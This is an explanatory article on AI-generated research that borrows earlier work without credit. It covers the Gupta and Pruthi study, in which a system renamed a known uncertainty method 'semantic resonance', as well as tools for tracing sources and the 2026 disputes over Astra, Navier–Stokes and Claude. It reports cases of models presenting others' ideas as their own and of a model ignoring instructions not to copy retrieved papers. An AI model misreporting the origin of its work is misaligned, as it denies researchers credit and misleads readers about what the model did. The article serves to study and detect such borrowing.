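A larger problem is that Mossel treats reasoning and retrieval as alternatives, although most intellectual work involves both. He writes that the same output is evidence of one or the other, depending on whether the training data contains a near-duplicate. Claude 3.5 Haiku used both when it recalled two facts and combined them to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the AI solutions to problem 728 and three others, stresses that they closely follow earlier human arguments, and that the one for 728 appears to draw on the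 work of the mathematician Carl Pomerance. That solution was neither plagiarism nor reasoning alone, since nobody had found an earlier solution for the model to repeat, but Pomerance deserves credit for the approach.

Mossel cites a study as evidence for retrieval. In it, models did much worse on school mathematics problems after researchers changed the names or numbers. The study tested models from 2024 and earlier, so it provides little evidence about systems that have since proved open theorems with every step checked by machine.

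The third step has some support. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. In that case the model had retrieved other people's work, and people eager to see reasoning described it as the model's own.

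But believing that someone can reason does not normally excuse plagiarism. Human researchers reason, and they also forget their sources, as the experiments on cryptomnesia show. Universities and journals respond by expecting authors to search the literature, asking referees to point out missing references, and publishing corrections. They could apply the same rules to results from models. Haste may be a bigger problem than any theory of what models do. According to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, 25 leading mathematicians complained in an open letter in September 2026 that AI companies often rush to announce solutions, which leaves no time to cite relevant earlier work.

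Feng and colleagues point out that the comparison with people fails in one respect, because a human mathematician's result very rarely turns out to be already known in this way. They suggest that many of the AI solutions are so simple that they would have attracted no attention if a person had found them. The solution to problem 1089, for example, was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that Erdős had asked the question. Referees are used to looking for well-known predecessors and are less likely to find a remark like that.

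Mossel's remedy is to make four things public for any discovery credited to an AI system: the code used to train the model, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself, and the full transcript of prompts and replies. The transcript should include every conversation that contributed, because some chatbots carry information from one conversation to the next. He considers the training data the most important of the four. No major commercial developer releases it, though IBM has published the data, training procedure and model for its Granite family.

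The transcript is the easiest to provide because researchers can save it themselves. It would show two of the four routes fairly well, since readers could see what the user typed and, if the log includes searches, which documents the model retrieved. They would not see a rumour that led someone to choose the problem. Access to the model and its training code would let outsiders repeat the work, which is otherwise difficult because developers keep updating their models.

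A searchable copy of GPT-5's training data would show whether Alon's paper was in it. Even if it wasn't, the model could have borrowed the idea from a text that the search missed, since, as Mossel points out, the same idea can appear in another formulation or language. If the paper was there, somebody would still have to show that the proof came from it. One way would be to train a second model without the paper and see whether it could still find the proof, but training a model of that size would be enormously expensive.

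## How experts trace an idea to its source

Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, so they usually start from the idea in the model's answer and look for someone who published it first. This takes knowledge of the field and a lot of time. Software can help, but so far it has been much better at comparing two documents than at finding an earlier source to compare with the answer.

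### Thirteen experts told to presume plagiarism

Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts a collection of 50 research documents written by AI systems. They told the experts to presume that each document was plagiarised and to search for published work with the same method. Earlier studies had asked reviewers only how good and how new a proposal seemed. In one, by Si and colleagues, reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than human ones.

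The system built by Si's team wrote 40 of the documents. Four were sample proposals from the team's paper, and 36 were new proposals on 12 topics in natural language processing, such as machine translation and reducing hallucination. The other ten documents were sample papers by The AI Scientist, a tool from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that generates an idea, writes and runs the code, and writes up the results.

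Each of 12 experts chose the three of five new proposals closest to their own specialism. Reading one proposal and searching for its sources often took more than an hour. The experts scored each document on a five-point scale.

| Score | How the method relates to earlier work |
|---|---|
| 5 | Its steps match an existing method one to one |
| 4 | A significant part comes from existing work |
| 3 | It partly overlaps with existing work |
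| 2 | It slightly resembles existing work |
| 1 | It is completely new |

Gupta and Pruthi then asked the suspected source papers' authors to compare the two texts, and adjusted the scores to match their replies. Twelve documents (24%) had a confirmed score of 4 or 5, rising to 18 (36%) when claims that no source author had confirmed were included. According to their published abstract, another 32% of the ideas partly overlapped with earlier work. The experts judged only two documents completely new.

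### How a known method became "semantic resonance"

The clearest example is "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposed method for estimating how sure a model is of an answer. The model answers the same question in several ways, and the method measures how strongly the answers support one another and records the results in a "resonance graph". An earlier paper had already estimated uncertainty from the similarity between a model's answers and recorded the similarities in a weighted adjacency matrix.

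A small example shows that these are the same. Suppose a model answers a question three times. Answers A and B have a similarity of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and answer C has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The weighted adjacency matrix is a table of these similarities, in which each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
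| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 |

One simple measure of uncertainty is 1 minus the average entry. Here it is 1 − 5.2/9, or about 0.42. It would be 0 if all three answers agreed completely.

Someone could also draw the answers as a graph of three points joined by lines, with a thick line between A and B and thin lines to C. The graph, with its line weights, contains the same information as the table. Calling the graph a "resonance graph" doesn't change the calculation.

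Expert reviewers had already read this proposal as one of the samples in Si's study, but they were judging its quality and had no particular reason to suspect copying. A reviewer who did check would naturally have searched for the proposal's own terms, and a search for "semantic resonance" is unlikely to lead to a paper about adjacency matrices.

In their replies to the paper's peer reviewers, Gupta and Pruthi compare the task to finding bugs in a program. People who expect bugs find more of them, and others can confirm that each bug is real.

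### Searching by mechanism

The example suggests a procedure that a reader can use on any idea from a model.

1. Rewrite the method in plain words and leave out every name the model has given it. "Build a resonance graph" becomes "score how similar each pair of answers is, and put the scores in a table".
2. Match each step to a standard operation in the field. Scoring pairs of items and treating the scores as a network is a common technique, and a specialist will know what it is usually called.
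3. Search for the combination of operations and the purpose, such as "pairwise similarity", "sampled answers" and "uncertainty". The model's own terms are the least useful ones to search for.
4. Read the likeliest source in full, compare the two methods step by step, and ask the source's authors whether they agree.

The second step also helps separate borrowing from common knowledge. In many papers, researchers ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, as in semantic entropy, described earlier, so that step alone would not point to any one source. The evidence for borrowing is that the more specific steps after it also match, in the same order and for the same purpose.

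The same procedure would work on the earlier example, a researcher's test for summaries that the model renamed "counterfactual anchoring". In plain words, the test changes facts in a document and checks whether a summary reports the changed facts or the original ones. A search for that description has a fair chance of finding her paper, even though she never used the model's name for the test.

Asking the presumed source matters because outsiders often overestimate a resemblance. Source authors gave a score one point lower than the experts did in 33.3% of cases, and two or more points lower in 22.2%. An author who wanted credit would have had a reason to raise the scores, so the lower scores are some evidence that the source authors judged fairly. They also show that an expert's first verdict is provisional. A lowered score counts towards the 24% only if it is still at least 4.

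One of these authors was Byeongjun Park, an AI researcher at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. In January 2025, he learned by email that a paper by The AI Scientist had used methods from one of his papers without credit, according to Briefly's *What counts as plagiarism?*, an extract from a report in Nature. The AI-generated paper proposed a new design for diffusion models, which generate images, while his was about how to train them. Even so, he was surprised by how closely its core method resembled his.

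Park's case is harder to judge than the resonance graph because the two papers had different aims. Park said the methods closely resembled each other but did not consider them identical enough to be plagiarism. The developers of The AI Scientist dispute the charge of plagiarism, and they mark the tool's papers as AI-generated. Labeling them this way avoids claiming unearned credit but still leaves Park uncredited.

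### Why software rarely finds the source

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could do the experts' work. They had a system built on GPT-4o write 480 proposals, each deliberately plagiarised from a single published paper. They then tried to detect the plagiarism with different tools.

| What the detector had | Plagiarised proposals detected |
|---|---|
| A language model with the source paper in front of it | About 89% |
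| Language models that had to search for the source | 51% and 69% |
| Turnitin, on a smaller set | 0% |
| OpenScholar, on a smaller set | 0% |

Turnitin, the plagiarism checker that many universities use, mainly looks for matching text. OpenScholar searches scientific papers and writes answers based on them.

The first two rows suggest that models with a search tool miss plagiarism mostly because they fail to find the source. A model can usually recognise a disguised copy when it has both documents. Suppose that a model detects plagiarism 89% of the time when it finds the right paper and never when it does not. It would have to find the right paper in about 57% of cases to reach an overall rate of 51%, and in about 78% to reach 69%. Real searches don't fit this all-or-nothing assumption exactly.

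Every proposal in the set was plagiarised, so a program that answered "plagiarised" every time would score 100%. These figures therefore do not measure how often the tools would wrongly flag original work, which a university would also need to know before using one.

The test may also be easier than real cases. Each proposal copied one paper, while a model left to itself may combine parts of several. A detector would then have to find more than one source, and none of them would match the whole proposal.

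Systems that generate research ideas often include their own novelty checks, and the borrowed documents in the study had passed these checks. In a separate evaluation of The AI Scientist, researchers in Germany and Singapore found that the system checked novelty with superficial keyword searches. It classified micro-batching, a well-established way of training a model on a few examples at a time, as an original contribution. Hurried reviewers make the same mistake, because a keyword search misses papers that describe the same method under a different name.

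Research papers written by language models can be easy to recognise. A classifier using titles and abstracts could tell papers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet from human ones with 98.6% accuracy, and papers by GPT-4o with 97.6%. The models' papers were also less varied than the human ones. But this kind of classifier only detects machine-written text, so an investigator would still have to find out whose idea the text contains.

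The AI Scientist can produce a manuscript quickly, for roughly $6 to $15, but an expert may then need more than an hour to look for the sources of its method. If many people submit such manuscripts, journals and conferences will not have enough experts to check them all this way.

### How far to trust the 24% figure

One of the paper's peer reviewers wanted it substantially revised and resubmitted, while another thought it close to deserving an award. It appeared in the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where it won an Outstanding Paper award.

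Several reviewers objected to the instruction to presume plagiarism, since people looking for a resemblance may see one that is not there. Asking the source authors to confirm a match reduces this risk but does not remove it, because Gupta and Pruthi told those authors about the suspicion too. A better test would mix in proposals known to be original and count how many the experts wrongly flagged.

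Gupta was one of the 13 experts. Early in the project, he assessed ten of the sample documents and gave six of them a score of 4 or 5 before the source authors had replied, a higher rate than in the collection as a whole. The final figure uses the corrected scores for those six, but the study would be more convincing if the investigators had not scored any documents.

Gupta and Pruthi argue that 24% is probably too low, because most proposals had only one expert reader and a second might have found sources the first had missed. This is plausible, since experts can't recognise papers they haven't read. But a second reader might also have disagreed with the first, and source authors lowered more than half of the scores they reviewed. The sample is also small. Even if the experts made no mistakes, 12 documents out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate between about 14% and 37%.

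The experts read no human-written papers, so the study has no direct comparison with how often human researchers borrow methods without credit. When a reviewer raised this, Gupta and Pruthi used a model to search old conference reviews for complaints that amounted to a score of 4 or 5.

| Conference | Papers | Share with such a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| ACL 2017 | 123 | 0.8% |
| ICLR 2017 | 349 | 6.3% |
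| CoNLL 2016 | 19 | 5.3% |
| NeurIPS 2017 | 499 | 1.8% |

About 3% of these 990 papers drew such a complaint, far below 24%. But the conference reviewers, unlike the experts behind the 24% figure, were not told to presume plagiarism, and Gupta and Pruthi's main argument is that reviewers without that instruction overlook borrowed methods. If ordinary reviewers missed the resonance graph, they will have missed human borrowing too. The real human rate could therefore be well above 3%, and we can't tell from this comparison how far the models' rate exceeds it.

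The award did not lead to a new control group. In the talk *Detecting AI Slop in Research and Beyond*, which mentions the award, Pruthi again says that experts read only AI-generated research and that the human comparison comes from peer reviews.

Most of the documents also came from one system, so the result may not apply to others. That system retrieves related papers before it proposes an idea, which one reviewer thought would naturally lead to similar ideas. Gupta and Pruthi replied that the model is instructed not to copy or build on the papers it retrieves. If some of the sources were among those papers, the model was not following its instructions; otherwise, the ideas probably came from training. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations or rule out independent rediscovery, because the scale measures resemblance and not how an idea reached the model.

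All the documents were about machine learning and were written by models from 2024. Newer models may borrow less, or their borrowing may be harder to detect. The study shows that idea-writing systems produced a substantial number of unacknowledged close copies, and that experts who had reason to look could find them. It does not measure how common such copies are in AI-written research in general.

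### GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems

Mathematics makes part of this work easier, because a theorem has a precise statement and an investigator knows what an earlier solution would have to prove. Even so, the best-known false claim of an AI discovery was about mathematics. The October 2025 announcement described earlier credited GPT-5 with solving ten Erdős problems, but GPT-5 had only found solutions that were already published.

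The mistake was about what "open" means on Thomas Bloom's site. Feng and colleagues quote a more exact description than Bloom's own: a problem is open if, roughly, at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none. Erdős scattered his problems across many papers and talks, and mathematicians have sometimes spent time on ones that somebody had already settled.

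OpenAI's later account, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (November 2025), was more careful. It lists the ten under the heading of locating previously published solutions, and names another ten problems for which GPT-5 found noteworthy partial progress in the literature. At the end of October the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open, so finding ten solutions that its contributors had missed was useful.

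GPT-5's success doesn't conflict with the poor results of the plagiarism detectors, because the tasks differ. GPT-5 started from the statement of a problem, and a paper that solves it must prove that statement or something that implies it. A detector has no fixed statement to search for, because it starts from a method that a model has described in new terms.

### How Google DeepMind sorted new proofs from old ones

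The Google DeepMind study by Feng and colleagues sorts new results from known ones more carefully than any other. On the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao, they published how many answers from Aletheia's run on the 700 open problems survived each stage of checking.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed as possibly correct | 212 |
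| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Answers that seemed to be new | 5 |

Of the 200 answers, 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were correct but worthless, because they solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, and that version was usually trivial. Sometimes the website or Erdős himself had left out a condition, and sometimes Aletheia had misinterpreted a technical term.

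Of the remaining 13 problems, Aletheia solved two fully and three partly, and the team found no earlier solution to any of these. For five more, Aletheia correctly reported that the literature already contained a solution. The last three are the "independent rediscoveries" discussed earlier.

Aletheia presented eight full or partial solutions as its own work, and three of them turned out to be known. Only these three raise the question of borrowing, and the team's warning about "subconscious plagiarism" applies to cases like them. When Aletheia reported a published solution, it credited the source, as a good research assistant should.

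Searching the literature was the longest and hardest part of the study, harder than checking the proofs. Formal proof checkers such as Lean cannot help with the search, because a correct proof passes whether it is original or copied.

Feng and colleagues first searched the literature themselves, then showed the solutions privately to outside specialists, who recognised more of them. Asking people who know the likely sources is the last step of the expert's procedure. The team still calls its count of new results an upper bound, since an earlier solution may turn up for any of them. They think it highly plausible that people had found all the apparently new solutions years before and never thought them worth publishing.

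People sometimes claim a result is new before doing this search. On social media, people briefly celebrated GPT-5.2 Pro for solving problem 333, but Aletheia had already found the solution in the literature, and Feng's team corrected the claim. An answer can even be older than the problem. In 1947, Marshall Hall published a counterexample to the conjecture in problem 707, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

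A new solution may also rely heavily on existing work. The solution to Problem 652 follows immediately from results published by other mathematicians. The team's experts thought that none of the five new solutions deserved its own research paper, and that some were at the level of an exercise for graduate students who knew the literature. Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* similarly describes AI systems in mathematics more generally as still mostly reworking techniques from the existing literature.

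Investigators also need to establish what people contributed. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* reports that some people mistakenly thought one of the AI system's outputs had relied on a human's observation, which would have meant that the AI had not solved the problem on its own. Tao vouched that the AI had solved it on its own, and others could follow what had happened in a public discussion thread. Outsiders cannot make the same check when a company announces a result without such a record.

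All this searching takes time. Feng and colleagues point out that people who claim AI is accelerating science usually count the tasks it did faster than a person would have, but rarely subtract the hours spent on wrong answers or on checking whether a right one was plagiarised.

### Tools that search the training data

When a developer publishes a model's training data, a program can search that data for the model's words. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built OLMoTrace to do this for its OLMo models. A user selects a reply, and within seconds the tool highlights passages that also occur in the training data and shows the documents they came from.

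The training data contain trillions of tokens, too many to read through for each query, so OLMoTrace uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To look up a phrase, the program checks whether it would come before or after the middle of the list and discards the half that can't contain it. It repeats this with the remaining half until it finds the phrase or has no positions left to check. Searching 4 trillion positions takes at most 42 halvings.

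The tool looks for the longest stretches of the reply that appear word for word in the data. Most short matches are meaningless because phrases such as "on the other hand" are common, so the tool favours long stretches of rarer words. It ranks the matching documents by relevance to the whole reply.

The Creativity Index, which Ximing Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses similar matches to measure how much of a text someone could assemble from existing writing. It counts a word as unique if the word is not part of any run of at least L words that also appears in a large reference collection. The index combines the shares of unique words found for a range of values of L.

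If a ten-word sentence contains a six-word run that appears on a website, and no other matches of five words or more, its share of unique words is 0.4 at L = 5 or L = 6, because only the other four words are unique. At L = 7 the run is too short to count as a match, so the share is 1. A text made largely of long borrowed runs has a low share even at high values of L. The method can also match runs that differ by a few words of similar meaning. Lu and colleagues found that the index was on average about two-thirds higher for professional writers than for language models.

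Both tools are useful for tracing wording, but neither is designed to trace ideas. For example, the model that wrote the resonance graph proposal replaced the established terms with new ones, so a search for shared runs of words would find little. The Creativity Index might even rate the proposal as highly original, because its invented terms appear nowhere else.

A match in OLMoTrace does not show that a particular document caused the reply. If a sentence appears in 500 training documents, the model may have learned it from any of them, or from all of them together. It could also have produced a short phrase without learning it from any of them.

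Closed models are a more basic obstacle. Nobody outside OpenAI can run a tool like OLMoTrace on GPT-5's training data. Researchers can compare GPT-5's output with a public collection of web text, as Lu and colleagues did for the models they studied, but the collection may lack documents the developer used or contain documents the developer left out.

A searchable copy of the data would be most useful after an expert had identified a likely source. The expert could then search for the paper's title, authors and technical terms, so the model's wording would not need to match anything in the data. For the resonance graph, the expert would search for the earlier paper on adjacency matrices.

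## Three disputes over credit for AI discoveries

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced discoveries by their AI systems, and outside specialists recognised ideas or results they had been working on themselves. Their complaints raise two questions. The first is whether a company gave enough credit to published work, which anyone with the expertise can check by comparing papers. The second is whether unpublished work reached a model through the researchers' own conversations with it, and the companies hold most of the evidence about that.

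### A group that is not sofic

On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results by an internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions would cost a customer roughly $2,000. Staff prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the collection was 249 pages long and the Lean proofs had no unproven steps.

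The result that attracted most attention was about groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if shuffles of a finite set of points can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. More exactly, for every finite set F of elements and every margin of error ε, there has to be a number n and a rule φ that assigns a shuffle of n points to each element, such that

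- for any g and h in F, φ(gh) and the combination of φ(g) and φ(h) agree on at least (1 − ε)n points;
- for any g in F that does something, φ(g) moves at least (1 − ε)n points.

The integers under addition are an easy example. Suppose n points lie in a circle and the integer k moves every point k places along. Shifting by 2 and then by 3 is the same as shifting by 5, so the first condition holds exactly. Any k between 1 and n − 1 moves every point, so the second holds too if n is large enough. Mikhail Gromov introduced the property in 1999, and for 27 years nobody knew whether every group had it, until Astra constructed one that does not.

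In *On the existence of non-sofic groups* (2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, the Dresden mathematician Andreas Thom describes reading the first draft. He saw that the crucial step, Proposition 2.3, relied on Gábor Kun's work on expander decompositions and on a theorem that he and Kun had published in 2019. (Expanders are networks that have few links per point but are hard to cut into large separate pieces.) He thought the model had used the theorem very cleverly, but that the short proof needed no new techniques. He was pleased, because he had always hoped the theorem would have an important application.

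Thom objected that the announcement described the ten problems as having seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade", although one of the solutions depended on a 2019 paper. He wrote to Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI that this was intellectually dishonest. Sellke largely agreed that the text needed revising, and OpenAI changed it. The original sentence was defensible on a narrow reading, since Kun and Thom had not constructed a non-sofic group, but most readers would have concluded that the field had made no progress before Astra.

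The paper credited earlier work better than the announcement did, at least in this case. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, said that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly. He blamed a "big PR machine" that wants to sound as impressive as possible.

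A complaint about another of the ten results is more serious because it concerns the paper itself. Astra had improved the best known upper limit on how densely balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that the paper presented it as its own. He called this effectively plagiarism and said it pointed to research misconduct. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and planned small updates to the paper that week. If Miller is right about the match, the case meets three of the four conditions for uncredited borrowing. The argument could plausibly have reached Astra from a paper published ten years earlier, but nobody has shown that it did.

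### Thom's question about his ChatGPT sessions

Over the preceding months, Thom and a colleague had used ChatGPT for long discussions of the same techniques and possible extensions of them. Thom also asked OpenAI whether these conversations had been part of the model's training data or accessible to it while it worked, which comparing papers could not settle. He wondered how the model had found his route, because most specialists had expected a non-sofic group to come from elsewhere, such as the theory of quantum games, which had already produced solutions to related problems.

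On this point, Sellke replied only that it "did not happen". Thom accepted at the time that the techniques were public and that their use was no evidence that his conversations had influenced the model. He changed his mind about the reply, though not about the evidence, when OpenAI gave a more cautious answer in the Navier–Stokes dispute, denying that it had looked at specific users' data but not ruling out an indirect effect through training. Thom had asked Sellke about both possibilities and couldn't tell whether he had denied both or only direct access. Thom now calls Sellke's reply "materially misleading", and Notebookcheck reports that he considers it dishonest in hindsight.

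Sellke may have had good grounds for his denial, but he did not give them. Thom wants OpenAI to disclose the privacy settings that applied, the relevant datasets and saved versions of the model, and what it means by "de-identified" data. On 29 June, he had opted out of having his conversations used for training. As he points out, users cannot check that a company respects this setting, and it does not affect earlier conversations that the company may already have selected.

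### Blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations

On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (how strongly the fluid resists shearing) and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. When ν is 0, these become the Euler equations.

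The question is whether a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", with the speed somewhere growing without limit in a finite time. The official problem allows four answers. Under statements A and B, smooth flows stay smooth when no outside force acts. Under C and D, some smooth force can make a smooth flow break down. A and C concern unlimited space, while B and D concern space that repeats periodically. OpenAI says that its system proved C and D. In its solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin.

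At first sight, allowing a force makes the problem trivial. One could write down any flow u that blows up, put it into the equation, and call whatever is left over f. This generally fails because f blows up as well. A much simpler equation shows why:

du/dt = u² + f

If u = 1/(1 − t), then u becomes infinite at t = 1. Both du/dt and u² equal 1/(1 − t)², so they cancel and f is 0. If u = 1/(1 − t)² instead, du/dt and u² no longer cancel, and f also grows without limit. For the Navier–Stokes equations, someone has to find a flow whose acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

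Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed this approach over several years. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, extended it with a great deal of help from Claude and from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by a Belgian researcher, explains that they made the forces smoother and applied the method to other equations, including the Euler equations. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the underlying ideas and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

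The table sets out the two efforts side by side. Some of the dates come only from one party's own account.

| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears rumours that two Millennium problems have fallen, and sets the model to work on all the open ones |
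| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours | |
| 5 September | | Agents complete a Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI staff | Finishes checking the proof in Lean and approaches the pair |
| 7 September | Publish the Euler result | |
| 8 September | | Publishes the Navier–Stokes result |

According to The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026), mathematicians had not agreed by mid-October on whether OpenAI's 166-page proof solved the problem. Specialists found the proof hard to read, and several research groups were still working through it.

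### How similar the approaches were

Buckmaster had not seen OpenAI's proof when he made his complaint. His suspicion began when he heard that it used a force. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* quotes him calling this "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else trying that approach.

OpenAI wrote that the two sides' proofs "differ significantly", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the approaches appeared to be different, which Buckmaster disputes. The clearest difference concerns the Euler equations, for which OpenAI says its agents found blow-up without any outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge used one. But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. These statements are compatible if both sides used smooth forcing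 but built different flows. Specialists would need to compare the two papers to determine whether the constructions also match in detail.

The forced version was also part of the official problem. OpenAI says it gave different versions to different groups of agents, and that some groups received C and D. An agent trying to prove C will look for a force because the statement of C includes one. It would still need to discover how to keep the force smooth, and the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were an obvious place to learn about that. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and those papers may also have been in the model's training data. The main text of OpenAI's announcement names Buckmaster and Alpöge but neither of the Madrid mathematicians, so there is a question about credit for published work even if private drafts played no part.

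The rumour is a third possible influence. Altman wrote that OpenAI tried the problem because of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a similar one. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* distinguishes this from using confidential drafts, which would be a serious breach of confidence, and from arriving at the method independently, which would be legitimate. A company that learns that a problem is within reach can put thousands of agents on it at once. OpenAI representatives said that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, far more than most mathematicians can spend. The essay treats this as a question of fairness, not plagiarism. A hint about the method would be closer to borrowing, but the published accounts do not establish exactly what OpenAI's staff had heard.

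Bubeck first told Alpöge that the model had needed "very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. According to OpenAI's own account, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. Bubeck replied that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much to the mathematics. Both descriptions can be true, since organising a search takes different skills from supplying the key idea.

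### Drafts in Codex

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether the new model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training.

OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, added that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access.

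The denial is about people reading the drafts and agents fetching them, while the concession is about training. De-identification does little to protect an idea. If a user types "This is Tristan. The force stays smooth if the two largest terms cancel in this way", it removes the name but leaves the mathematics.

The dates do not rule out an effect either. The pair got their Euler result on 15 August, OpenAI started training the new model on 28 August, and during the search it switched the agents to a version that had been trained further. Conversations from the second half of August could have entered the training data, if OpenAI's rules allowed it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that by default OpenAI does not train on what enterprise customers type, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. Live Science could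 not establish which kind of account Buckmaster had used.

It is also unclear what training on usage data would involve. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, asks what a company means when it says that data helps "improve model performance". OpenAI's sentence could mean that the model learns to predict the text of a conversation, which could teach it an idea, or that the company counts how often users reject an answer, which would pass on almost nothing about Buckmaster's mathematics.

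### The argument over authorship

The two sides also disagree about what happened on the phone. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives both accounts and notes that nobody independent has checked them.

Buckmaster says OpenAI made him two offers. In the first, the pair would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would follow with Navier–Stokes. In the second, he would write up the Navier–Stokes proof himself, without Alpöge. He says Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship" and, when Buckmaster said he would go public, asked why he would ruin his career.

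Bubeck denies asking to remove Alpöge from the authorship of his own work. He says he was talking about a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. According to Bubeck, the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Buckmaster says the collaboration was personal and involved neither employer. Bubeck apologised for the career remark, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words". He also pointed to his first message to Alpöge, in which he offered the pair all the academic credit for the result.

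This argument is more about manners and contracts than about where the proof came from, but it has some bearing on credit. OpenAI was willing to recognise the pair's priority while it believed that they had solved Navier–Stokes, which suggests that it was not then trying to hide a debt to them. However, the offer does not show whether the proof drew on their work, and it did not extend to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

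### An enzyme system

The third dispute is over Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre says that his group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared drafts about it with Claude. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that it knew of no published description of the system.

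In this case the expert recognised the enzyme system itself rather than a method, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of borrowing than it would be in mathematics. An enzyme system exists in nature, and two groups can find it independently. The evidence would be stronger if, for example, Claude's account had drawn the same debatable conclusion as the drafts about what the system does, or had divided it into parts in the same unusual way.

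Anthropic says that it trained Claude on no user transcripts and that no description of the group's work was in print. If both are true, Claude cannot have learned of the work from drafts in transcripts or from a published description. But without a published description, Anthropic also lacks the innocent explanation that was available to OpenAI in August, when the techniques had been public for years. Neither statement rules out that somebody who had heard of the group's work suggested where to look. Only the project's prompts and messages would show whether anyone did.

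Mestre's group may well have understood the system first, and dated drafts and laboratory notebooks could show that even if Claude never learned anything from them. Scientists usually formally credit a discovery to whoever publishes it first, but a company that learns of four years of earlier work can still acknowledge it.

### What the evidence can and cannot show

People who suspect borrowing in these cases point to similarity, timing, the rarity of the approach, and the company's access to the work. Each of these counts as evidence only so far as it is likelier when the model used the private work than when it did not. In terms of odds,

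odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence, if used) / P(evidence, if not used)

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 10 that private drafts influenced a model's proof. They think the proof would use a similar method 90% of the time if the model had learned from the drafts, and 60% of the time if it had learned only from published papers. Finding a similar method then multiplies the odds by 1.5, raising the probability from about 9% to 13%. If nothing about the method had been published, the 60% might instead be 1%, and the same similarity would multiply the odds by 90 and raise the probability to 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Thom was right that the use of a published technique proves little.

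In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI says it began work when it did because it had heard a rumour. This explains how two solutions could arrive within days of each other without anybody having read the drafts.

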